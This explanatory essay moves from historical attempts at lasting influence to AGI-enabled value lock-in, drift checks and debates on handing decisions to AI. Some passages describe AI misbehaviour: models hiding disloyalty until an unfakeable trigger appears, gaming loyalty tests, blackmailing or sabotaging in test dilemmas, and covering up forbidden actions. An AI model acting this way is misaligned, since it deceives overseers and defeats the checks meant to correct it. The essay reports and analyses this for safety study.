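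Confucius (551–479 BC) never found a ruler willing to adopt his programme. Mozi, born around the time Confucius died, argued that people should care about strangers as much as about their own families. His followers became experts in defending cities against sieges. In the third century BC the philosopher Han Fei named the Confucians and the Mohists as the two most prominent schools of the day, so an observer would have had little reason to expect one to outlast the other. The Qin dynasty, which united China in 221 BC, preferred a third school, Legalism, which relied on strict laws and punishments. Confucianism did not become the official doctrine until the reign of the Han emperor Wu, more than 300 years after Confucius died. By then Mohism had almost disappeared, perhaps because a united empire had little need for independent siege experts.

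Emperor Wu also kept many Legalist methods of government, so Confucius succeeded only in part. His teachings lasted because later rulers found them useful, and those rulers chose which parts to follow. One result was the imperial examination system, which tested candidates on Confucian texts until 1905. Voth describes a study that found people today are better educated in the parts of China where more candidates once passed the highest examinations.

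The framers of the American Constitution planned for later generations, and much of what they designed still operates, including the presidency, the two houses of Congress and the Supreme Court. They had less control over how people would use these institutions. Many of them feared political parties, but two had formed within a decade. They expected the electors who choose the president to use their own judgement, but electors soon became party loyalists. In 1800 this produced a tie between two candidates from the same party, and the country had to amend the Constitution. The framers also left the dispute over slavery unresolved, and it led to a civil war in 1861.

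A rule can stay the same while its effect changes. The U.S. Constitution gives every state two senators, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the largest state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming. The framers preserved the rule, but they could not have known how much extra weight it would eventually give voters in small states.

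### Franklin's arithmetic and Ford's charter

Franklin's aim was much narrower, which makes his success easier to judge. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for a second century. By his calculation, that would grow to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of the time.

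When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Franklin's arithmetic was correct, but small differences in interest have large effects over such long periods. At 4 per cent instead of 5, £1,000 grows to only about £51,000 in a century. Factories had also replaced much of the apprenticeship system, so the cities struggled to find borrowers who met his conditions. Boston put most of its money elsewhere and later used some of it to found a technical school that still trains people for skilled work. Franklin did not foresee the decline of apprenticeships, but the managers could still serve his purpose because they understood it.

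The Ford family left much vaguer instructions. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000 and a charter that allowed it to spend money on scientific, educational and charitable purposes. Shares in the car company later made it one of the richest foundations in the world, and giving it those shares let the family avoid a large inheritance tax while keeping control of the company. By the 1960s the foundation was paying for civil rights work and other liberal causes. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation owed its existence to capitalism but showed little sign of recognising this in its work.

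Critics often cite the case as a warning that institutions drift from their founders' aims, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the founders never stated their aims clearly and the staff broke no written instruction. A more detailed charter could have been too rigid. If Franklin had allowed his managers only to lend to former apprentices, the money might have sat idle.

### Planning a few decades ahead

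In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for historical cases that would show whether people can usefully plan for events several decades away. One was Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Sinick found Arrhenius's model surprisingly good for its time. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow, and he wrongly thought a warmer climate would be good for people. A government that acted on his advice might have burned more coal for humanitarian reasons.

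Sinick was less impressed by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in the mid-twentieth century that automation would soon cause mass unemployment. Sinick thought Wiener could have made better predictions with the evidence available at the time. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a famous study of population and natural resources, held up better than Sinick had expected. Sinick concluded that it had made no important predictions that turned out to be wrong. Critics often say that its forecasts failed, and Sinick thought that both they and the book's defenders had misrepresented it.

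Sinick learned little about the question from several other cases, including Cold War planning. MIRI published the findings as preliminary and drew no confident conclusion from them. The findings cover too few cases to show how often long-term plans succeed, but they show how easily people misremember old forecasts, which makes successes and failures harder to count.

### The argument from past failures

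Sceptics argue that attempts to influence the distant future have a bad record. Most religions, dynasties and utopian communities have vanished, and those that survived often became something their founders would have disliked. Anyone who starts a similar project today should therefore expect to fail, unless they have strong evidence that theirs is different.

The usual reply is that nobody has a representative sample of attempts at lasting influence. We mostly know about the attempts that left a trace. If we study only those, we will overestimate how often people succeed and may credit the survivors' success to habits that the failures shared. This is survivorship bias. Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that historians remember half of the successes but only 1 per cent of the failures. About a third of the remembered attempts will then be successes. If historians remember 5 per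 cent of the failures instead, the figure falls to about 9 per cent, even though the true success rate is still 1 per cent.

Survivorship bias makes the record of attempts at lasting influence look better than it is, which may favour the sceptics, but some successes are also hard to see. If a treaty prevented a war in 1900, no one can point to the war that didn't happen. Many past planners cared mainly about their own fame or their family's power, and few had good evidence about what would work. We can therefore infer less from their failures about people with better evidence and different aims, just as we could infer little about antibiotics from medieval doctors' failure to cure the plague.

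Researchers can list nearly every case of some kinds of attempt at lasting influence, such as national constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of the constitutions written since 1789 fail within about 19 years. If every constitution faced the same constant risk, the chance of one lasting as long as the American one has would be about one in 5,700. Only a few countries had written a national constitution by 1800, so luck alone is a poor explanation for its survival. Something about the document or the country must have lowered the risk. It could be the constitution's design, but it could also be the country's wealth, its distance from powerful enemies, or the reverence Americans came to have for the document.

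This list supports the sceptics' view of the typical attempt, but it also shows that some attempts have much better odds than others. It measures only whether a constitution survived, not whether it did what its authors wanted. To measure that, someone would have to collect plans from an archive without knowing how they turned out, write down each planner's aim, and only then look up the results.

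## How the long-run future could become fixed

Half of all national constitutions fail within about 19 years, so it may seem odd to suppose that an institution could last for a million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their paper for Forethought, look at why governments have failed so far. Some lose wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Others fall to coups, often because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technology also changes people's values, as farming probably did when it brought people together in larger and less equal groups.

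Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI could remove all of these causes. AI systems need not grow old, and an army of AI systems that shared the government's goals would not join a coup. A government that already dominated the world could then keep the same goals for millions of years. It would have to store an exact record of the goals, build AI systems that pursued them, stop the goals from changing as those systems learned, and protect itself from disasters and enemies.

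### Storing a set of values

People have preserved the Bible for some two thousand years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about gene editing. A more detailed document would leave fewer gaps. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company Anthropic uses to train its AI model, Claude, describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. But no document can cover every case that will come up in a million years.

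Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing a mind that understands the values. It could be a digital copy of a human brain, if anyone learns to make one, or an AI system that has discussed many unusual cases with the institution's founders. Later generations could start it up and ask it what to do. The values could be almost anything, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or a rule that people must always make big decisions democratically.

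A stored mind would be a very large computer file, and files pick up errors. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of every bit (each 0 or 1 in the file) and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion.

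The copies also need regular repair. The table is for a file of a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. Each copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping each year, and once a year a machine resets all the copies of each bit to their majority value.

| Copies | Chance that a vote fails | Wrong bits expected after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No vote | About 430 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 3 million |
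| 5 | 1 in 100,000 trillion | 10 |
| 7 | About 3 in 100 billion trillion | 0.00004 |

Seven copies would probably preserve the whole file without a single mistake. Without the yearly repairs, three copies would be almost useless, because after a million years the majority would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Engineers also have codes that need much less storage.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If the copies are all in one building, a meteor strike could destroy them all at once. Even a one in a billion yearly chance of this would be over 300 times greater than the chance that a three-way vote fails. An institution would therefore keep its copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, and replace any that were lost.

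### Building AI that pursues the values

Even with a perfect record of someone's values, an AI system might not act on them. The problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend is called the alignment problem. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that nobody has solved it, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI systems would need to be only about as capable as people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Their values would also need to match those of the institution's founders only approximately. For example, an AI system enforcing a weapons ban could judge some borderline cases differently than the founders would, as long as it stopped all the flagrant violations.

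AI systems might be more reliable than human officials, who also want status and a comfortable life. Developers can put an AI system through thousands of simulated crises before trusting it, and they may learn to read its intentions from its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could probably solve the easier problem with enough time and money. If people built powerful AI without solving it, the three think AI systems with unintended goals would be more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave human politics as it was.

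### Checking for drift

Error correction can keep a computer's stored data intact, but it can't prevent value drift, meaning unplanned change in a system's goals. An AI system that governs has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can shift them, and the same may be true of AI.

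The proposed remedy is to keep the original system and regularly start fresh copies of it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. If an AI system had run a province for 200 years and decided that democracy no longer required elections, a fresh copy of the original could review its reasons and overrule it.

The fresh copy would know nothing about those 200 years, so somebody would have to brief it, and the briefing could mislead it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depend on which argument a copy heard first, something has gone wrong.

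Majority votes help here too, but only against random drift. If three systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they share a flaw from their training, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time, like a single system. Copies of one original are especially likely to share its flaws.

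A disloyal system might also behave well until it saw a signal that testers could not fake. For example, it could wait for someone to show it the factors of a particular huge number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that other systems supervise it whenever anything resembling such a signal appears, or inspect its internal workings for a plan to wait for one.

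Some arguments might change the mind of every copy that heard them. An institution that feared drift above all else could refuse to consider these arguments, or even stop all philosophy and all new technology. This would make stability much easier, but the institution would never find out whether its values were mistaken. The three authors hope that few institutions would choose this. They also warn that repeatedly resetting AI minds could do serious harm if those minds can suffer.

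### Preventing disruption

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilisation for good. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an AI civilisation would be much harder to destroy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust they throw up blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines that ran on nuclear power could wait for the dust to clear, and no biological disease could infect them.

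In principle, AI systems could watch human enemies, with one system assigned to each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, so watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, far more than the average person in the world earns. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold every decade. If that continued, a year of watching one person would cost about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect AGI to make the world much richer.

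They doubt that a dominant institution would have to go that far. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it, or from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. If its own AI systems were really loyal, it could let everyone else criticise it freely. They are least sure about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

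### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't rule out sources of drift that nobody has thought of. They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since a civilisation that lasted only that long could stop changing altogether. To last trillions of years, it would need more technology, because it would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Leaving aside aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

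This describes what people could do with AGI if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to it. None of this means that lock-in is likely, or that it would always take a deliberate effort. If people stopped ageing, had no more major technologies to invent and could easily align AI with any goal, the world's values might stop changing without anyone intending it.

### Other ways for change to stop

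MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds several mechanisms that could make the effects of early choices last, including immortality. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, or train an AI system to imitate it, and fill the government, police and army with copies of himself.

The copies in the army would probably do more to keep a dictator in power than the long life would. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age can end their rule.

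Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been designed to be loyal. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas win partly because the old scientists who oppose them die. If moral ideas spread the same way, even a free society could unintentionally end moral progress by passing its exact values on to the next generation.

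People may eventually be able to edit their own minds. A believer could make himself permanently unable to doubt his religion, and others might do the same under social pressure. Some changes would last because the person would have no wish to undo them, as when a man gives himself the desire to obey his teacher and to keep that desire.

Critics reply that self-editing would make the world less stable, because many people would use it to explore, and those who fixed their beliefs would lose out to more adaptable rivals. That is a good reason to doubt that self-editing could lock in a whole civilisation's values while competition continued. Self-editing would be much more dangerous if the people who fixed their beliefs already had no rivals.

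MacAskill describes three ways rivals and surprises might disappear. First, at technological maturity, people would have discovered every major technology, so no new invention could upset the existing order. Second, power could become concentrated in one country, company or person. A dictator might still choose to give up power or rethink his values, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him. Third, if defence became much easier than attack, even weak groups could hold what they had indefinitely.

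Star systems might be very easy to defend, because any attacker would have to cross an enormous distance. If so, the first division of space could last. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AI takes over research. Sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies within reach, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

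### How brief power could become permanent

A group would not need all this technology at the beginning. If the leaders of a world government could be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Ten such stages, each twice as long as the one before, last 10,230 years in total. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each stage, the leaders or their successors have a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of lasting through all ten. If they instead faced a 5 per cent risk of losing power every decade, they would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

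Even with the doubling, a constant 5 per cent risk per stage would bring the regime down eventually. After 20 stages, or about 10 million years, it would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving. But the leaders might also get better at keeping power. If their risk of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves at each stage, the chance that they last through every stage, however many there are, is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90.

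So just over half of the total risk comes in the first 10 years. If the first stage has a 50 per cent risk and the risk again halves at each later stage, the chance of lasting forever falls to 29 per cent. People who want to prevent this kind of lock-in would do best to act early, while the regime is still weak.

The calculation assumes that holding power for one period makes it easier to hold power for a longer one. This was true of few past rulers, because they aged and their enemies also acquired new weapons. The assumption is more plausible for a government that spends each period improving its AI systems, but nobody has evidence of how fast its risk of losing power would fall.

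Many people would probably try to lock in the future they want. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 of them died, and by 1350 none were left in Europe. Rulers might also build very stable institutions for selfish reasons. If AI made political and technological change a hundred times faster, staying in power for 50 years would mean surviving as much upheaval as the world used to see in 5,000 years.

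People can start locking in values before they know which ones they want to keep. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a government could first secure peace, then become surer of its other values over hundreds of years. It might lock those values in gradually, rather than on a particular day. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something like this, if the United States leads in AI and builds their liberal ideals into the institutions that follow.

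### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, where variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He bases the estimate largely on these mechanisms.

Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely today. If events by 2100 moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, with equal probability, they would remove a third of the variance. If there were instead a one in three chance that events this century completely determined the outcome, and otherwise nothing changed, the expected variance would also fall by a third.

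His figure is a judgement, not a calculation. To reach it, he has to believe that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it will speed up technology enormously, that some people will then try to fix the course of the long-run future, and that they will often succeed. If each of these four steps has a 75 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 32 per cent, so someone could arrive at a third while being fairly confident of every step. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the combined chance is only about 6 per cent.

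The variance of possible long-run futures can fall without anyone being in control. If two alliances fought a war and the winner's values then lasted for a million years, the future would be far less open, even if a storm or a faulty radar had decided the war.

### Whether people can install values in AI

Experiments on today's AI models give some evidence about whether people can install values reliably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports attempts to stop Anthropic's older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of extra training.

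| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Almost three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on the conversations about other people's dilemmas worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit, while training on cases like the test did not. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix an AI system's values for a million years, because the system could learn to pass its loyalty tests without becoming more loyal.

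Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through a different kind of further training. This is encouraging evidence about drift, though it covers a single course of training rather than centuries of experience. The team could not rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

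A related experiment suggests that people can install many different values in AI models, as the lock-in argument requires. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written set of values, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. So developers who check only the examples may not know which values they have installed.

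The proposed checks for drift also depend on whether people or loyal AI systems can see what a model is thinking. This is getting harder in one respect. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, used to aim mainly at understanding them completely. Over the past year it has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

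None of this shows that lock-in is impossible. Today's companies are racing each other, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with no rivals and plenty of time. But that institution would first have to become dominant, and it may rely on badly understood AI systems to get there. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right to worry, people could lock in values that nobody meant to install.

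### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters disagree widely about when people will build AGI, partly because they define it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on how to score such forecasts, compares several of them. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* reports the figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The latest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the research group AI Futures Project.

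| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | Median 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median 2050 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers | Probably 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

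The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecast after METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Before then, even the member who expected AI of this kind soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The panel's median of 2050 is probably too late. It combines the views of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both groups, especially superforecasters, had expected AI to advance too slowly. The leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

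The difference between 2027 and 2050 matters much less for MacAskill's estimate than for alignment, because either date leaves at least half a century for the events he describes. But if AI can replace the best researchers next year, people have very little time to learn how to install values reliably, unless AI does much of that work for them.

### Rivals, aliens and distance

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values still change. Software never ages, but programs stop working properly as the systems around them change. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning can't affect.

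The drift checks partly answer this objection because they don't require a separate part for values. An AI institution could ask its original system whether the institution has drifted, while a city can't ask its first inhabitants. But the checks would fail if the world changed so much that the original system could no longer understand the questions.

Hanson's other main objection is that no single power is likely to take over. He thinks this could plausibly happen only in Bostrom's scenario, where one AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he considers that scenario unlikely. MacAskill has since argued that a small lead could be enough if the growth rate kept rising. Suppose one country's capability is 1 divided by the number of years left until a fixed date ten years away, and its rival follows the same path a year later. At the start, the leader is only 10 per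 cent ahead. After nine years it is twice as capable as its rival, and just under eleven months later it is eleven times as capable.

The leader would have to use its advantage quickly, because real growth would hit physical limits and its rival might then catch up. The rival might also steal the leader's technology, or threaten nuclear war before falling too far behind. Lock-in could also happen without a single winner. Two countries could build AI systems together to enforce a permanent treaty, or each could fix its own values at home and keep a stable share of the world's power.

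Even a government that ruled all of Earth's descendants might eventually meet aliens. Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and his co-authors agree that aliens could end a lock-in, since they might be stronger than we are when we meet. But a billion-year lock-in would still last a thousand times longer than the million years that most of the argument concerns.

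Distance might cause trouble much sooner. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could supervise distant settlers. Critics expect the settlers' societies to diverge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could carry its own copy of the original values and make its own checks, so it would not need instructions from home. The expeditions could also share a procedure for settling any differences when they met.

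This works only if almost every settlement stays loyal. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each star had one settlement, and each settlement had a one in a billion chance of ever drifting, about 100 would drift. When defence is easy, loyal neighbours can't force a drifting settlement back into line, though it can't conquer them either. If it drifts while some stars are still unclaimed, it may spread faster than the loyal settlements and end up with most of the galaxy.

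## Who should decide, and what later generations are owed

Anyone who sets out to keep a society stable for a million years first has to decide what it should be like, and almost nobody who will live in it can help choose. A common answer is that the future should be "human-centred", but people mean at least three things by this. Some want people to keep making the main decisions. Others want people's wellbeing to come first, whoever decides. Still others would be content if human values, such as fairness and curiosity, guided the future after AI systems had replaced people.

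Suppose 10,000 people die on a country's roads every year, and AI drivers would cut this to 1,000. Most voters enjoy driving and refuse to give it up. If humans should keep control of decisions, the voters should get their way, even though 9,000 more people would die each year. If wellbeing comes first, it would probably be better for an AI government to overrule them. Someone who cares only that human values guide the future would not mind who made the rule, or even whether the passengers were human, as long as whoever made it weighed lives against freedom as thoughtful people do.

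These goals conflict less when people can reverse a decision. Voters could allow AI drivers but keep the power to ban them, which would save lives without giving up control. After fifty years, though, few people would know how to drive, and a ban might halt the economy. People would then have lost much of their power without anyone taking it from them, which is the kind of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

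Some philosophers think it is a mistake to put people at the centre. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, argued that how we treat an animal should depend on whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. A future with happy people, human rulers and human values could be human-centred in every sense and still have ten times as many factory farms. People in that future could also mistreat any AI systems that were able to suffer.

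This is a strong objection to putting people's wellbeing first, because it is hard to explain why a pig's pain should count for less than an equally bad pain in a person. It is a weaker objection to letting people keep making the decisions. Small children can't vote, but their interests still count, and people could look after animals' interests similarly, though so far they have mostly done it badly. Giving every sentient being a share in the decisions could also go wrong. If each digital mind had a vote, someone with enough computers could win every election by copying one a billion times.

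### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The argument followed a report on the news site Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. The report does not show how many employees think this.

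People who hold this view often use the example of self-driving cars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

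Other executives were already objecting to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

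Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or its right to govern itself in order to become safer or more efficient. In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

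The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some decisions are hard to classify. Sharing out an economy's income, for example, is a large part of what governments do, even if someone describes it as a task for an AI system. Otherwise the three men differ less than their language suggests. They all say people should stay in control, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more of people's work.

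Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks most of the industry quietly expects AI to replace people as the driving force in society. In a lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball said that people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*. If he is right, many people in the industry are helping to build what Assadi would call an evolutionary future.

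People could also keep every formal power and still lose control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then still choose governments without knowing what their choices would do.

### Keeping AI as a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks people should avoid this problem by not building such systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Systems with only one or two of these properties can be very useful. For example, a program can predict the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist and do nothing else. Only a system with all three properties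 could replace people entirely.

Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to this combination. Governments would require companies to report the computing power they use, set hard caps on it, make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm they cause, and apply stricter rules to riskier systems. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

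Aguirre would object to AGI even if it treated people well, because the future would then belong to it. In "The choice before us", the last chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he compares people in that situation to spoiled children. Someone who put wellbeing first might be happy with that situation. Aguirre does not want to prohibit AGI forever, but he thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to allow it.

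His plan would be hard to carry out because AGI could give its owners a decisive advantage, and people have rarely managed to refuse technologies like that. The plan also depends on his assumption that AI tools can provide most of the same benefits. About 10 million people die of cancer every year, so if AGI would have found cures five years sooner than the tools, waiting would mean a great many deaths that could have been prevented. Even with so many deaths, waiting might be justified if it avoided a permanent loss of control.

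Humanity as a whole has no established way to make decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. They think AI companies and countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The hunters would all rather have the stag, and they chase hares only because they don't trust one another.

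Suppose that slowing down is worth 10 to each company if they all do it and nothing if any of them races, while racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. A company should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all the others will. If it has one rival, which is 80 per cent likely to slow down, it should slow down too. If it has five such rivals, acting independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so it should race.

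Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need reliable ways to check on each other more than they need a world government. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems, but Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators whom the companies engage, using the companies' definitions of danger, will not reassure a rival government, though an assembly might. Reassurance will not be enough, however, if some country would rather win the race than slow down with everyone else, because that country is not in a stag hunt.

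### Jefferson and Madison

Even a fair assembly of everyone alive would leave out the people who will live with its decisions longest. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, when he was the American minister in Paris and the French were writing a constitution. He argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it. He reasoned that a dead man has no natural right to make the next occupant of his land pay his debts, and that a generation likewise has no right to make the next one pay its debts.

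Jefferson used a French table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died to work out how long a generation's decisions should bind people. If that many people were born every year and died at those ages, there would always be 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be gone, so he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after 19 years. People live longer now, so the same calculation would probably give more than 30 years.

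One of his examples was a French king who borrows money in Genoa to spend on food and drink. The lenders ask for nothing for 19 years, and then for 12⅝ per cent of the loan a year forever. This is equivalent to charging 5 per cent interest and letting it compound for the first 19 years, since 0.05 × 1.05¹⁹ is about 0.126. By the time the payments began, most of the people who had enjoyed the money would be dead.

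Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can simply repeal a law they dislike. He replied that unequal representation, bribery and factions often prevent them. Suppose most people want to repeal a law, but the repeal bill must clear three obstacles and has a 60 per cent chance of clearing each. The bill will succeed only 22 per cent of the time. If the law expired automatically, its opponents would not need to pass a bill.

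In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison answered that the same obstacles would make good laws hard to renew. In the example, a law that most people wanted to keep would lapse 78 per cent of the time. Madison feared that most property rights would disappear if legislators missed the renewal deadline, that property would lose value as the deadline approached, and that the country might be left with no government.

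Madison also thought the living owe something to the dead. Nature gives people only the earth in its natural state, so people who use the improvements earlier generations made should accept the obligations that come with them. Some debts mainly benefit the people who repay them. A country that borrows to fight off an invader, for example, may save later generations from foreign rule. Madison's test was that the debts people inherit should not exceed the benefits their predecessors left them.

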